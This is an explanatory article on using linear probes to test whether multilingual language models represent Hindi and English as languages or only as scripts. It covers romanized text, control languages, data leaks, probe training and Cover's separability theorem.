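# Language-identification probes: testing whether a model represents Hindi and English as languages or only as scripts

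## What a language-identification probe measures

A language-identification probe is a small classifier that predicts the language of a text from a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes while processing the text. A researcher runs labeled sentences through the model, records the activations at one layer, and trains the classifier on them without changing the model. If the classifier then labels new sentences correctly, the activations contain information that distinguishes the languages. Researchers use these probes to find out whether a multilingual model represents the language of its input, and at which layers.

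Distinguishing Hindi from English is too easy a test. Hindi writers normally use the Devanagari script and English writers use Latin letters, so a single character is enough to tell them apart without a language model. A perfect score could mean that the activations encode the input's language, whatever its script, or that they encode only the script, which happens to coincide with the language label.

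### From a sentence to hidden states

*One Form to Transfer Them All* (Zhang, Jencks and colleagues, 2026) uses the example sentence किताब बहुत अच्छी है। (*kitaab bahut achchhii hai*, word for word "book very good is"), which means "The book is very good."

Before a model processes either sentence, a tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are pieces from a fixed vocabulary, usually of 100,000 entries or more. Most current tokenizers start from bytes and merge the sequences that occur most often in their training text into longer pieces. In UTF-8, the standard way of storing text as bytes, a basic Latin letter takes one byte and a Devanagari character takes three, as *Fewer Words, Not Fewer Tokens* (2026) notes. Vowel signs count as separate characters. The Hindi sentence therefore has 20 characters and 54 bytes, and the English sentence has 22 of each.

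The number of tokens those bytes become depends on how much Hindi the tokenizer's training text contained. Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam (2026), in *The Indic Token Tax in 2026*, counted tokens for 2,009 sentences in parallel translation. GPT-4's tokenizer needed 4.78 times as many tokens for Hindi as for English, roughly one per Devanagari character, while GPT-4o's needed 1.57 times as many. Tokenizers also often split Hindi words where a reader of Hindi would not. *MorphTok* (2025) reports that the tokenizer of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, split off a vowel sign as its own token 12,330 times in 1,024 Hindi sentences. Even a tokenizer built for Hindi can do this. In *HindiLLM* (2024), the word आप ("you") is one token, but आपका ("your") is split into two, the second of which is only the final vowel sign.

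Hindi and English text share almost no tokens, however finely the tokenizer splits them, because every byte of a Devanagari character has a value that never occurs in plain English text. The two example sentences share only the space. Even their final punctuation differs, since the Hindi sentence ends with a danda (।) instead of a full stop. *Alternative Input Signals Ease Transfer in Multilingual Machine Translation* (2021) describes the small overlap between texts in different native scripts as mostly punctuation, digits and English words.

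The model next replaces each token with a vector from a lookup table, called the token's embedding. In Llama 3.2 1B, a smaller Meta model, this vector has 2,048 coordinates. The vectors then pass through 16 layers. Each layer updates every token's vector, first by mixing in information from earlier tokens (attention) and then by transforming each vector separately. A token's vector after a given layer is its hidden state, *h*. The vector for है ("is") at first depends only on that token, but after a few layers it can also depend on the earlier words about the book and how good it is. To get one vector for a whole sentence, researchers commonly average its tokens' hidden states or use the last token's hidden state.

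*On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a linear classifier can recover the input token from its hidden state very accurately in the earliest layers, least accurately around the middle of the network, and somewhat more accurately again after that. Almost no token occurs in both Hindi and English text, so a classifier that can identify the token can separate the two languages perfectly, even if the model doesn't represent either language.

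### The probe

A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the coordinates of a hidden state and turns it into a probability:

$$p(\text{Hindi} \mid h) = \mathrm{sigmoid}(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \mathrm{sigmoid}(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here *w* holds one weight per coordinate and *b* is a constant, so the probe has 2,049 adjustable numbers for one layer of Llama 3.2 1B. The sigmoid maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The probe classifies a sentence as Hindi if this value is above 0.5 and as English if it is below. Training adjusts *w* and *b* to make the probabilities of the correct labels as high as possible on the training sentences.

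A toy model with two coordinates makes the difficulty visible. Suppose that the first coordinate is 2 for Devanagari text and 0 for Latin text, while the second is 2 for Hindi and 0 for English. The Hindi sentence then sits at (2, 2) and its English translation at (0, 0). With *w* = (2, 0) and *b* = −2, the Hindi sentence gets 2·2 + 0·2 − 2 = 2, and sigmoid(2) is about 0.88. The English sentence gets −2, which gives about 0.12. Both answers are right. Now write the Hindi sentence in Latin letters, *kitaab bahut achchhii hai*, which puts it at (0, 2), and compare three probes, all with *b* = −2:

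| Weights *w* | Hindi in Devanagari (2, 2) | English (0, 0) | Hindi in Latin letters (0, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0), script only | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| (0, 2), language only | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| (1, 1), both | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.50 |

The three probes give identical outputs on ordinary Hindi and English, so no amount of such data can show which of them training has produced. Gradient descent from zero weights would treat the two coordinates alike, because they always change together in the training data, and the romanized sentence would end up near the boundary. In a real model, nobody knows beforehand which coordinates, if any, play these roles.

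*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) proposed the method for networks that recognize images, and compared probes to thermometers that take readings throughout a network without influencing it. In ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, the probes' error fell from 94% after the first block of layers to 31% after the last. Later layers cannot contain more information about the input than earlier ones, since they compute everything from what the earlier ones pass on, but they can make that information easier for a linear classifier to use. The same applies to language identification. The input bytes already determine the script, and a probe measures how accessible that fact, or some fact correlated with it, is to a linear classifier at a given layer.

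Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces probing to studies from 2015 that predicted grammatical and semantic properties from word vectors. Multilingual BERT, a Google model trained on Wikipedia text in 104 languages, later became the usual model for studying language identity. Libovický, Rosa and Fraser (2019), in *How Language-Neutral is Multilingual BERT?*, trained a linear classifier to identify a sentence's language from its averaged hidden states and reached an accuracy of 0.919. When they subtracted each language's mean vector from its sentences, accuracy dropped to 0.285. Much of what the classifier relied on was therefore a shift shared by every sentence of a language, which could equally well come from the script.

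Larger and newer models give similarly high scores. Kim and Lee (2025), in *How Language Directions Align with Token Geometry in Multilingual LLMs*, probed six models on English, Spanish, French, German and Chinese, using the hidden state of the last token. At the embedding stage, accuracy was near the 20% expected from guessing. After the first layer, it was between 93% and 100%, depending on the model. The choice of token helps explain the jump, because the last token is usually a punctuation mark and its vector contains nothing about the rest of the sentence before the first layer. Kim and Lee report an overall average of 99.8%, which is higher than any of their per-model averages across layers (85.5% to 96.2%). They conclude that the models separate languages by something other than surface script. Script alone cannot explain the result, since four of the five languages use Latin letters,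 but differences in vocabulary might.

The choice of languages can affect a probe's score more than the choice of layer. Martins and Dunn (2026), in *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, trained probes on every layer of Llama 3.2 1B to distinguish 200 language varieties. They report F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed and false identifications. Thai, which shares its script with no other language in their data, scored 0.99 or 1.00 in every layer. Hindi scored between 0.74 and 0.77, the lowest of the languages that Meta officially supports in the model, because the probe confused it with other languages written in Devanagari. A probe that separates Hindi from English almost perfectly therefore does so partly because the other Devanagari languages were left out. The Hindi score is also evidence that the model represents more than script, because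 a probe with access to the script alone would have had to guess among several Devanagari languages and would have scored much lower than 0.74.

### Hindi, its scripts and its neighbors

Hindi shares the Devanagari script with Marathi, Nepali and Sanskrit (*ILID*, 2025). People also often type Hindi in Latin letters in text messages and on social media, with no standard spelling. *Improving Informally Romanized Language Identification* (Benton, Gutkin and colleagues, 2025) lists four attested spellings of संपूर्ण ("complete"): *sampoorn*, *samporan*, *sampuran* and *sumpoorn*. Romanized Hindi mixed with English is called Hinglish, though some writers, including Arimbur and colleagues, use the word for romanized Hindi in general.

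Romanized text is much harder to identify, even for programs built only to identify languages. On a benchmark of Indian languages that Benton and colleagues describe, the best earlier systems correctly identified nearly 99% of native-script texts but only a little over 80% of romanized ones. Some of the difficulty comes from Urdu. Spoken Hindi and Urdu are mutually intelligible, and linguists often treat them as two forms of one language, but Urdu uses a Perso-Arabic script. The example sentence in Urdu is کتاب بہت اچھی ہے۔, and its romanization in Zhang and colleagues' comparison is identical to the Hindi one. A probe that separates native-script Hindi from native-script Urdu may therefore be detecting little besides the script.

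English loanwords can make the language of a single word ambiguous. स्कूल ("school") is an ordinary Hindi word that came from English, and someone typing Hindi in Latin letters may well spell it *school*. Only the surrounding words then show which language the writer is using. Such words are useful for a probe because a hidden state that still marks them as Hindi must have drawn on the context.

### Four claims, from weakest to strongest

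High accuracy on native-script Hindi and English could serve as evidence for four different claims, and each needs its own test.

The weakest claim a probe can support is that the script can be decoded from the model's hidden states. A direct test keeps the language fixed and varies the script. *The Latin Substrate* (Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues, 2026) did this with 900 sentence pairs from a translation benchmark, each with one version in native script and one in Latin letters. In Llama-3.1-8B, the probe distinguished the two versions of Hindi almost perfectly in later layers but hardly better than chance in early ones. The early result is puzzling because the two versions share almost no tokens, and it is a reason not to read too much into the exact shape of a layer-by-layer curve.

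A stronger claim is that the language can be decoded regardless of script. To support this claim, a probe trained on Devanagari Hindi and Latin-script English must label romanized Hindi as Hindi, even though all the Latin-script text in its training data was English. In the toy model, only the weights (0, 2) pass this test. Accuracy on native-script text, however high, doesn't show how a probe would do on romanized Hindi.

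The claim that the model uses the signal is stronger still, and Belinkov's main criticism of probing concerns this step. The probe is trained separately from the model, so it can exploit a regularity in the hidden states that the model doesn't use for its own predictions. To show that the model uses the signal, researchers have to change the hidden states by steering or ablation and observe what happens to the output. Even a successful intervention doesn't establish what the signal represents. Gurgurov and colleagues could switch a model's Hindi output from Devanagari to Latin letters while largely preserving its meaning. This is evidence that the model uses a script signal, but it doesn't test whether the model uses a language signal.

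The strongest claim, that the model understands Hindi, is the one least connected to the probe's result. A program that checks for Devanagari bytes separates Hindi from English perfectly without understanding either. Evidence of understanding has to come from tasks that require Hindi, such as answering questions or analyzing grammar, and performance on those tasks can depend on the script in ways that a separability score does not predict. In *How multilingual is Multilingual BERT?*, Pires, Schlinger and Garrette (2019) trained multilingual BERT to label parts of speech using only Urdu examples. It then labeled 91% of Hindi words correctly, even though the two scripts have no letters in common. But when they trained it on ordinary Hindi and English and tested it on sentences mixing the two, accuracy was 87% with the Hindi words in Devanagari and 50% with the same words in Latin letters. They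 suspect that the model's original training data contained no romanized Hindi.

A model that performs well on Hindi in both native and romanized script may still represent the two differently. In *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) looked in several models for units that are active mainly for one language. Native-script and romanized Hindi activated largely different sets of these units, even in larger models that handled romanized text well.

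## Choosing texts that separate language from script

Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, reserves 0900 to 097F (in hexadecimal) for Devanagari. The क at the start of किताब is 0915, and the T in "The" is 0054. A one-line program can check the first letter of a sentence and label the sentence Hindi if the letter's number is in the Devanagari range and English if it isn't. On ordinary text, the program will be right close to 100% of the time, failing only on unusual cases such as a Hindi sentence that opens with an English acronym.

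A probe can't do noticeably better than this program, so its score on such text could mean either that hidden states record only the script (the script explanation) or that they record the language, whatever its script (the language explanation). To decide between them, the researcher needs texts whose language can't be identified from their script alone.

### Two languages in two scripts

Writing each language in both scripts gives four kinds of text. The table shows the book sentence in each and the label that a probe trained only on the first two rows should give under each explanation. The last row spells out the English pronunciation in Devanagari, roughly *da buk iz verii gud*.

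| Text | Example | Script explanation | Language explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi in Devanagari | किताब बहुत अच्छी है | Hindi | Hindi |
| English in Latin letters | The book is very good | English | English |
| Hindi in Latin letters | kitaab bahut achchhii hai | English | Hindi |
| English in Devanagari | द बुक इज़ वेरी गुड | Hindi | English |

In the last two rows, a probe that follows only the script gets every label wrong, while one that follows only the language gets them all right. Researchers should report the two rows separately, because an average of 50% could come from a probe that performs at chance on both rows or from one that labels all romanized Hindi correctly and all transliterated English incorrectly.

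Comparing two texts that share a language or a script isolates the effect of the other factor. Hindi written in Devanagari and in Roman letters has the same words, grammar and meaning, so any difference in the hidden states comes from the script. Romanized Hindi and ordinary English share an alphabet, so a difference between their hidden states cannot come from the script. The same is true of Hindi and English when both are written in Devanagari.

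A little algebra shows what native-script text leaves undetermined. Let μ be the mean hidden state of one kind of text, with H or E for the language and D or L for the script. Averaging over the two scripts gives the effect of language, and averaging over the two languages gives the effect of script:

$$\text{language effect} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(\mu_{HD} - \mu_{ED}) + (\mu_{HL} - \mu_{EL})\right]$$

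$$\text{script effect} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(\mu_{HD} - \mu_{HL}) + (\mu_{ED} - \mu_{EL})\right]$$

The two effects add up to μ<sub>HD</sub> − μ<sub>EL</sub>, the difference between ordinary Hindi and ordinary English. In the toy model with two coordinates, the language effect is (0, 2), the script effect is (2, 0), and their sum is (2, 2). A researcher with only native-script text can measure the sum but can't separate it into the two effects.

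These averages are a fair summary only if language makes about the same difference in both scripts, which may not be true in a real model. Verma and colleagues found that romanized Hindi shared few language-associated units with native-script Hindi and almost none with English.

The test set should include English written in Devanagari, even though few people write whole passages that way. Without it, a probe could pass by separating ordinary English text from everything else. Such a probe would label romanized Hindi correctly, but only because it contains letter sequences that are rare in English. Testing the probe on द बुक इज़ वेरी गुड ("the book is very good") would expose the error, because it would label that Hindi too. However, words like बुक and गुड also appear in Hindi as borrowings, and a model has probably seen few complete English sentences in Devanagari. If a probe labels these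 sentences English, that is good evidence that the model represents the languages, but a probe's failure on these sentences alone is weaker evidence that it doesn't.

### Nepali, Urdu, Serbian and shuffled words

Comparing Hindi with other languages written in Devanagari keeps the script fixed without any artificial spelling. *Anuvani-LID* (Fernandes and Choudhary, 2026) counts at least ten languages written in Devanagari among the 22 listed in India's constitution. In Nepali, the book sentence is किताब धेरै राम्रो छ, which starts with the same word as the Hindi. The Unicode rule gives both sentences the same label, so it scores 50% on a balanced set. A probe that does better has access to more than the script, though it may rely on a few frequent words such as है and छ, the two words for "is". Marathi works in the same way. Bodo, a Tibeto-Burman language also written in Devanagari, allows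 a comparison with a language unrelated to Hindi.

Some boundaries between these languages are administrative. According to Fernandes and Choudhary, the Indian census groups 56 mother tongues under "Hindi", including Bhojpuri, which has 50.6 million speakers, and it counted Maithili as Hindi until 2001. A probe that confuses Hindi with Maithili may be reflecting a real similarity.

Urdu allows the opposite comparison, because its script differs from Hindi's but the colloquial language is nearly the same. The two differ much more in formal writing, where Hindi draws on Sanskrit and Urdu on Arabic and Persian. Nielsen, Kirov and Roark (2023), in *Distinguishing Romanized Hindi from Romanized Urdu*, collected 147 pairs of words that differ between the two, such as *shunya* and *sifar* for "zero" or *urja* and *tawanai* for "energy". Everyday sentences therefore make a cleaner test than encyclopedia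 articles, in which script and vocabulary change together.

Serbian avoids the vocabulary problem because it is a single language with two scripts in everyday use. "The book is very good" is *Knjiga je veoma dobra* in Latin letters and Књига је веома добра in Cyrillic, and a program can convert one into the other almost letter by letter. Karne (2026), in *One Language, Two Scripts*, prepared 30 Serbian sentences, each with a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence, in both scripts and in English. The tokenizer for Google's open Gemma models produced no shared tokens for the two scripts, yet the same sentence activated many of the same features in both. Serbian speakers use the scripts about equally often, so a model has probably learned from plenty of text in each. This is not true of Hindi, so a good result for Serbian shows what a model can do under favorable conditions that romanized Hindi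 may not offer.

Shuffled text instead tests whether a language signal depends on grammar or on vocabulary. Verma and colleagues randomly reordered the words within each sentence, which would turn the book sentence into something like बहुत है किताब अच्छी. The words and script stay the same, but the word order no longer means anything. If a probe scores as well on shuffled sentences as on normal ones, it can identify the language from the words alone.

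### Kinds of romanization

There are several ways to put Hindi into Latin letters, and a model may treat them very differently.

| Method | The book sentence |
|---|---|
| Conversion table with diacritics | kitāba bahuta acchī hai |
| The same table reduced to plain ASCII | kitaba bahuta acchi hai |
| Informal typing | kitab bahut achi hai, kitaab bohot acchi hai, and so on |

A conversion table replaces each Devanagari letter with a fixed Latin equivalent, so every word has exactly one spelling. This makes the method reproducible, but the result looks odd to people who type Hindi. A Devanagari consonant carries an *a* unless marked otherwise, and many tables write this vowel even at the end of a word, where Hindi speakers usually don't pronounce it. For example, the word that sounds like *kitaab* becomes *kitāba*. In *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali*, Pant, Newpane and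 colleagues (2026) found that 36.2% of the words in 1,233 Nepali sentences ended in such a vowel. A probe could learn to recognize converted text by its many final *a*'s alone, without using any other information about the language.

Plain ASCII also erases distinctions, such as the one between कम ("less") and काम ("work"), which both become *kama*. Pant and colleagues used the ITRANS scheme, in which capital letters replace diacritics, and then converted everything to lowercase. After this step, 13.8% of the words in their sample had a spelling that stood for two or more ITRANS spellings. The choice of convention also changed how the tokenizers split the text. Llama 3's tokenizer produced 2.71 tokens per word with the capitals, 2.36 in lowercase, and 2.26 after the researchers also removed the final vowels.

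Informal romanization follows pronunciation loosely and varies from person to person. Benton and colleagues trained several programs to imitate it, using spellings that people had produced. Given the sentence इनमें 33 स्कूल पिछले साल ही बंद हुए हैं ("Of these, 33 schools were closed last year alone"), the programs spelled the first word as *inmein*, *inamen* or *inmen*, and पिछले ("last") in four different ways. Romanized Urdu varies just as much. *Low-Resource Transliteration for Roman-Urdu and Urdu Using Transformer-Based Models* (2025) lists *kia*, *kya* and *keeya* as spellings of the word for "what".

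A model is most likely to have learned from the informal method, because that is what people type. *The Invisible Gap* (2026) gives the example *aap kaise hain* ("how are you?"). Pant and colleagues cite a health chatbot in Nepal whose users wrote 61.0% of their queries in romanized Nepali and only 23.2% in Devanagari. Romanized text is much scarcer in web training collections, partly because their filters discard text whose language a program can't identify with confidence. Hindi has more romanized text in these collections than any other Indian language. Benton and colleagues count 1.2 million romanized Hindi sentences in the clean part of MADLAD-400, a large multilingual collection, and no romanized Marathi.

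Newer models may also have learned from romanized text that another model produced. *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026) describes a training corpus for which Gemma 4 romanized native-script text in twelve Indian languages. Romanized spellings with diacritics mostly occur in scholarly books and library catalogs.

A negative result is therefore hard to interpret if the test text came from a conversion table. The model may represent the two scripts separately, or it may not recognize *kitāba bahuta acchī hai* as Hindi. Verma and colleagues romanized their texts with a conversion program, once with diacritics and once without, so their finding doesn't show how the same models represent Hindi as people type it. The Dakshina dataset could be used to check this, since it contains 10,000 Hindi sentences from Wikipedia that people romanized by hand, along with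 the originals. A careful experiment would use converted text, because only the script changes, and hand-typed text, because the model has had a chance to learn its spellings.

### How well classifiers do without the script

Programs that identify languages from text alone suggest how well a probe could do just by picking up spelling patterns. In *Bhasha-Abhijnaanam*, Madhani, Khapra and Kunchukuttan (2023) built a benchmark for India's 22 constitutional languages, 20 of which also appear in romanized form. They named the lack of training data and the similarity of some languages as the main difficulties with romanized text, and addressed the first by romanizing native-script text with a program. Benton and colleagues later improved on their results, mainly by varying how words were spelled in the training data.

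| Classifier, on 20 romanized languages | Accuracy | F1 (average over languages) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier, Madhani and colleagues | 71.5% | 63.3% |
| BERT model, Madhani and colleagues | 80.4% | 74.7% |
| Linear classifier trained on varied spellings, Benton and colleagues | 90.5% | 85.4% |
| The same, plus romanized text from the web | 92.2% | 88.2% |

The BERT model from the second row scored 96.0% when its test sentences, like its training sentences, came from the romanization program. It scored almost 16 points lower on human spellings, so training and testing a probe only on table-based text may overstate how well it handles text that people romanize themselves.

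The linear classifiers in the last two rows use character n-grams, which are short runs of letters. Benton and colleagues counted all runs of three to seven letters, so *kitaab* contributes *kit*, *ita* and *kita*, among others. Such a classifier is a useful baseline for a probe, and should be given exactly the same sentences. It will be hard to beat on romanized Hindi against English, since if it can distinguish 20 Indian languages from one another, it should have little trouble with English. A probe that only matches this baseline may have detected only spelling.

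The baseline fails when the script changes between training and test. If the training data contains Hindi only in Devanagari, no Latin n-gram is labeled Hindi, so the classifier will label nearly all romanized Hindi as English, just as the Unicode rule does. A probe that succeeds under the same conditions must be using information that the model added to the letters, so romanized Hindi is the most informative of the four kinds of text.

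Romanized Hindi and Urdu are harder to tell apart than most pairs of romanized languages. When Benton and colleagues tested on 11 languages, their best training set without web text raised F1 from 65.5% to 83.4% for Hindi and from 56.3% to 74.3% for Urdu. Urdu still had the lowest score of the 11, while Tamil reached 94.7%. Hindi and Urdu share most of their everyday words, and in Latin letters they share most of the spellings too. In Dakshina, for example, the word for "pass" appears as both *guzar* and *gujar* in each language.

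Some weak cues remain. Nielsen and colleagues trained a decision tree, a simple classifier that applies a short series of yes-or-no tests to n-grams, and it distinguished romanized Hindi from romanized Urdu with 85.6% accuracy. The letter *v* pointed to Hindi, and *q* and *z* pointed to Urdu, since their sounds are more common in words from Arabic and Persian. A much larger neural model, mT5, reached 96.7%, but different people typed the Hindi and Urdu sentences, so part of that score may reflect the typists' habits.

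A second experiment in the same paper shows how badly such cues can mislead. Nielsen and colleagues used mT5 to generate training text from prompts that contained a typically Hindi or typically Urdu word. The decision tree trained on this text classified 83.4% of the real sentences correctly. The neural classifier could memorize its training text almost perfectly but scored 49.2% on the real sentences, which is no better than guessing.

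They also applied the decision tree to the "romanized Hindi" section of mC4, a web collection that Google used to train mT5, and estimated that between 35% and 61% of it was Urdu. They call the estimate tentative and think the upper figure is too high. Even so, a model trained on mC4 learned romanized Hindi and Urdu from the same section.

Using speech removes the script. Fernandes and Choudhary trained a system on 54,643 hours of recordings to identify India's 22 constitutional languages and Indian English. On recordings of speakers who were not in its training data, it labeled 4.0% of the Urdu clips as Hindi. It labeled 19% of dialectal Hindi and 28% of spoken Hinglish as Urdu. They also report that mistaking Urdu for Hindi is the most common error on VoxLingua107, a dataset of 107 spoken languages. In their view, the choice between the two labels for colloquial speech is largely social.

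The low figure of 4.0% suggests that pronunciation and vocabulary are often enough to identify the language. Still, Hindi and Urdu are a regular source of errors in speech, although a single character tells them apart in their usual scripts. A probe that scores 100% on casual romanized Hindi and Urdu is therefore suspect, because something else in the data may be revealing the label.

### Leaks

Even with all four kinds of text, a probe can succeed for irrelevant reasons if the texts differ in something besides language and script. These differences are easy to overlook, but most are simple to check for.

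| Leak | Example | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | Hindi sentences about cricket, English ones about finance | Accuracy falls on a topic that was not in the training data |
| Length | One language needs more tokens | A classifier that sees only the number of tokens beats chance |
| Punctuation | Danda (।) in Hindi, full stop in English | Accuracy falls when all sentences end in the same way |
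| Digits | ३३ in Hindi, 33 in English | Accuracy falls when all digits have the same form |
| Names | Indian names in Hindi, British names in English | Labels change when the names change places |
| Loanwords | *school* in romanized Hindi | Errors cluster in sentences with many loanwords |
| Typists | One group typed all the romanized Hindi | Accuracy falls on text from other typists |
| Shared sentences | Versions of one sentence in both training and test data | The score changes when all versions stay together |

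Punctuation is especially likely to mislead a probe that uses the hidden state of the last token, since that token is often the danda. Some ways of romanizing leave the danda in place, so even a Hindi sentence in Latin letters contains a Devanagari character. Benton and colleagues similarly found that their classifiers associated certain punctuation marks with Kashmiri, possibly because of where the Kashmiri examples came from, so they removed everything except letters and digits.

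The number of tokens can leak which script a text uses, but which script takes more tokens depends on the tokenizer. GPT-4's tokenizer needs almost five times as many tokens for Hindi in Devanagari as for English. With a tokenizer designed for Indian languages, romanized text can take more tokens than the same text in its original script. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports that romanizing text with ITRANS multiplied the number of tokens by 1.84 on average across eight languages. A probe trained to separate the two scripts of Hindi could use that difference in length.

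Names and loanwords cause the most trouble in short texts, which contain few other clues to the language. Sentences still misclassified after training on Benton and colleagues' best synthetic set had a median length of 3 words, compared with 12 for sentences classified correctly both before and after the improvement. Many of the misclassified sentences contained English words or proper names. In the romanized sentence about the 33 schools, for example, both *school* and the number may look the same as in English. Dropping such sentences would make the test cleaner but less like real Hindi, so keeping them and reporting their scores separately is better.

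A leak can be present but have little effect on language identification. Fernandes and Choudhary worried that their speech system might recognize the recording equipment instead of the language. A linear probe could tell which collection a clip came from with a score of 0.90, compared with 0.25 for always guessing the largest collection. But when they erased this information from the system's internal representation, its language-identification score changed by only 0.1 points. The same check would work for topic or length in a text probe.

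Parallel corpora, which contain the same sentences in several languages, remove the topic leak. Verma and colleagues used FLORES+, a parallel corpus that covers many languages. Every Hindi sentence in it has an English counterpart on the same topic that mentions the same people and places. Names are still spelled differently, and differences in punctuation, length and loanwords remain after translation, so those checks are still necessary.

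Parallel text also creates the last leak in the table. Suppose the training data contain the book sentence in Devanagari, labeled Hindi, and the test data contain its romanized version. A probe that has learned to associate content about a very good book with the label Hindi will answer correctly without recognizing the language. If the test data contain the English version instead, the same association produces a wrong answer, so the leak can lower a score as well as raise it. Dividing the corpus by sentence, with all four versions of each sentence on the same side, prevents this leak. If the training data then include each sentence in both languages, its content occurs equally often with either label and can't help the probe.

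## Extracting hidden states and training the probe

FLORES-200, the corpus that later became FLORES+, has two parts, with 997 and 1,012 sentences. Lopo, Habibi and colleagues (2025), in *Language Surgery in Multilingual Large Language Models*, trained language-identification probes on the smaller part and tested them on the larger one. For Hindi and English, this split gives 1,994 training texts and 2,024 test texts, and no sentence appears in both sets in either language.

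The researcher runs each text through the model once, saves the hidden states of every layer, reduces each layer's states to one vector per text, rescales these vectors, and fits a separate probe for each layer. The result is a curve of test accuracy by layer. Every step involves choices, some of which can change the accuracy by tens of percentage points.

### Which layers and which tokens

Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, and its hidden states have 4,096 coordinates. One pass through the model produces the hidden states of all the layers, so probing every layer takes little more computation than probing one. It is also safer than relying on the last layer, because Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, found that vectors from the middle of a network often work better for other tasks than those from the end. Layer 0, the embeddings, should also be probed, to measure how well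 vocabulary alone identifies the language. A researcher reporting a single best layer should choose it using separate texts, because the highest of 33 test scores is partly due to luck.

In a model like Llama, each token's hidden state depends only on that token and the ones before it. Only the last token's hidden state can therefore reflect the whole sentence, which is the main reason to use it. But the last token may itself reveal the language, as a danda does. Ending every text with the same token, such as a line break, can fix this. The last token's layer-0 vector is then identical for every text, so a probe on it can only guess, and any success in later layers must come from information that attention has brought in from the rest of the sentence.

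The alternative is to average over all tokens, which makes the result less sensitive to any one of them. At layer 0, this average just summarizes which tokens the text contains, so a probe will separate native-script Hindi from English almost perfectly before the first transformer layer runs. Averaging can also reveal the text's length. Many models put a special marker at the start of every text, and since nothing comes before the marker, its hidden state is always the same vector *c*. In a text with 9 other tokens, the marker adds *c*/10 to the average, and in one with 39 it adds *c*/40. A probe could use that difference, so the average should leave the marker out.

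Lopo and colleagues' results show how much the position can matter. One of their two models was LaBSE, a sentence encoder trained to give translations similar vectors. It also has a start marker, but in this type of model the marker's hidden state can contain information from the whole sentence. A linear probe for 204 languages had an F1 of 93.5% in the first layer and 30.0% in the last when it used the marker's hidden state, compared with 95.1% and 70.9% when it used the average over tokens. A researcher who looked only at the marker would have concluded that most of the language information was gone by the last layer. Testing both takes little extra work and shows whether the conclusion depends on this choice.

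### Rescaling and regularization

Some coordinates of a hidden state vary over a much wider range than others, and the typical size of the whole vector changes from layer to layer. A common remedy is to standardize each coordinate by subtracting its mean over the training texts and dividing by its standard deviation. The test texts must be standardized with the same means and standard deviations, or information about the test set enters the procedure. Layer normalization instead rescales each vector by the mean and spread of its own coordinates. It makes vectors from different layers comparable in size, but a coordinate that is always large stays large.

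Rescaling matters because of how the probe chooses its weights. A regularized logistic regression minimizes

$$-\sum_i \log p(y_i \mid h_i) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w \rVert^2$$

where *y<sub>i</sub>* is the correct label of text *i*. The sum is small when the probe gives the correct labels high probabilities, and the second term is a penalty on large weights, with λ setting its strength. A coordinate with a narrow range needs a large weight to have any effect, so without rescaling the penalty would discourage the probe from using it.

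Without the penalty, the problem may have no solution. In the toy model with a script coordinate and a language coordinate, the weights (1, 1) with *b* = −2 classify both training sentences correctly, with a probability of 0.88 for the right label. Doubling all three numbers raises this probability to 0.98, and doubling them again raises it further. Whenever a probe can separate the training texts, larger weights fit better, so the fitting program stops only when it reaches its step limit.

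Among probes that fit equally well, the penalty also favors the one whose weights have the smallest squared length. In the toy model, the script-only weights (2, 0) give the same outputs on ordinary Hindi and English as (1, 1), but their squared length is 4 instead of 2, so regularization selects the probe that relies equally on script and language. This is statistically sensible because the probe doesn't depend on a single coordinate, but it means that a well-trained probe will tend to mix the two signals whenever both are available. The usual way to choose λ is to set aside part of the training texts, again splitting by whole sentences, and keep the value that works best on that part.

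### Why training accuracy means nothing

A probe on one layer of Llama-3.1-8B has 4,097 adjustable numbers, more than twice the number of training texts. It can label the training texts perfectly even if their labels are meaningless. Cover (1965), in *Geometrical and Statistical Properties of Systems of Linear Inequalities*, worked out when this happens. There are 2<sup>*p*</sup> ways to divide *p* points into two classes, and for flat boundaries through the origin of an *N*-dimensional space, the number of divisions that some boundary can achieve is

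$$C(p, N) = 2\sum_{i=0}^{N-1}\binom{p-1}{i}$$

The formula assumes that the points are in general position, which means that any *N* or fewer of them are linearly independent.

Orhan (2014) gives a short proof of the formula in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*. Suppose a boundary divides *p* points in some way, and a new point is added. If one of the boundaries that produce this division passes through the new point, tilting it slightly can put the point on either side, so the old division becomes two new ones. Otherwise it becomes only one. Requiring a boundary to pass through a given point removes one dimension, so *C*(*p*, *N* − 1) of the old divisions become two. Hence *C*(*p* + 1, *N*) = *C*(*p*, *N*) + *C*(*p*, *N* − 1), and the formula follows by starting from a single point, which can go in either class.

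A probe's boundary doesn't have to pass through the origin, because the probe has a constant *b*. The constant acts as a weight on an extra coordinate that always equals 1, so *N* is the number of coordinates plus one, as in the version of the formula in *Brains and pseudorandom generators* (2013). For three points in a plane, *N* is 3 and the formula gives 2(1 + 2 + 1) = 8, all the possible divisions. For four points, it gives 2(1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 possible divisions. If the four points are the corners of a square, the two impossible divisions are those that separate one pair of opposite corners from the other pair.

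When *p* is no larger than *N*, the sum covers all the binomial coefficients and the formula gives 2<sup>*p*</sup>. The 1,994 training texts are far below the limit of 4,097, so a linear probe could get 100% of the training labels right even if a researcher assigned them by coin toss. On new texts it would be right about half the time. *Counting the learnable functions of structured data* (2019) explains that the share of labelings a linear probe can fit perfectly falls to one half when there are twice as many points as dimensions, which here means 8,194 texts. The share falls steeply around that point, and with 10,000 texts the probe could perfectly fit almost none of the possible labelings.

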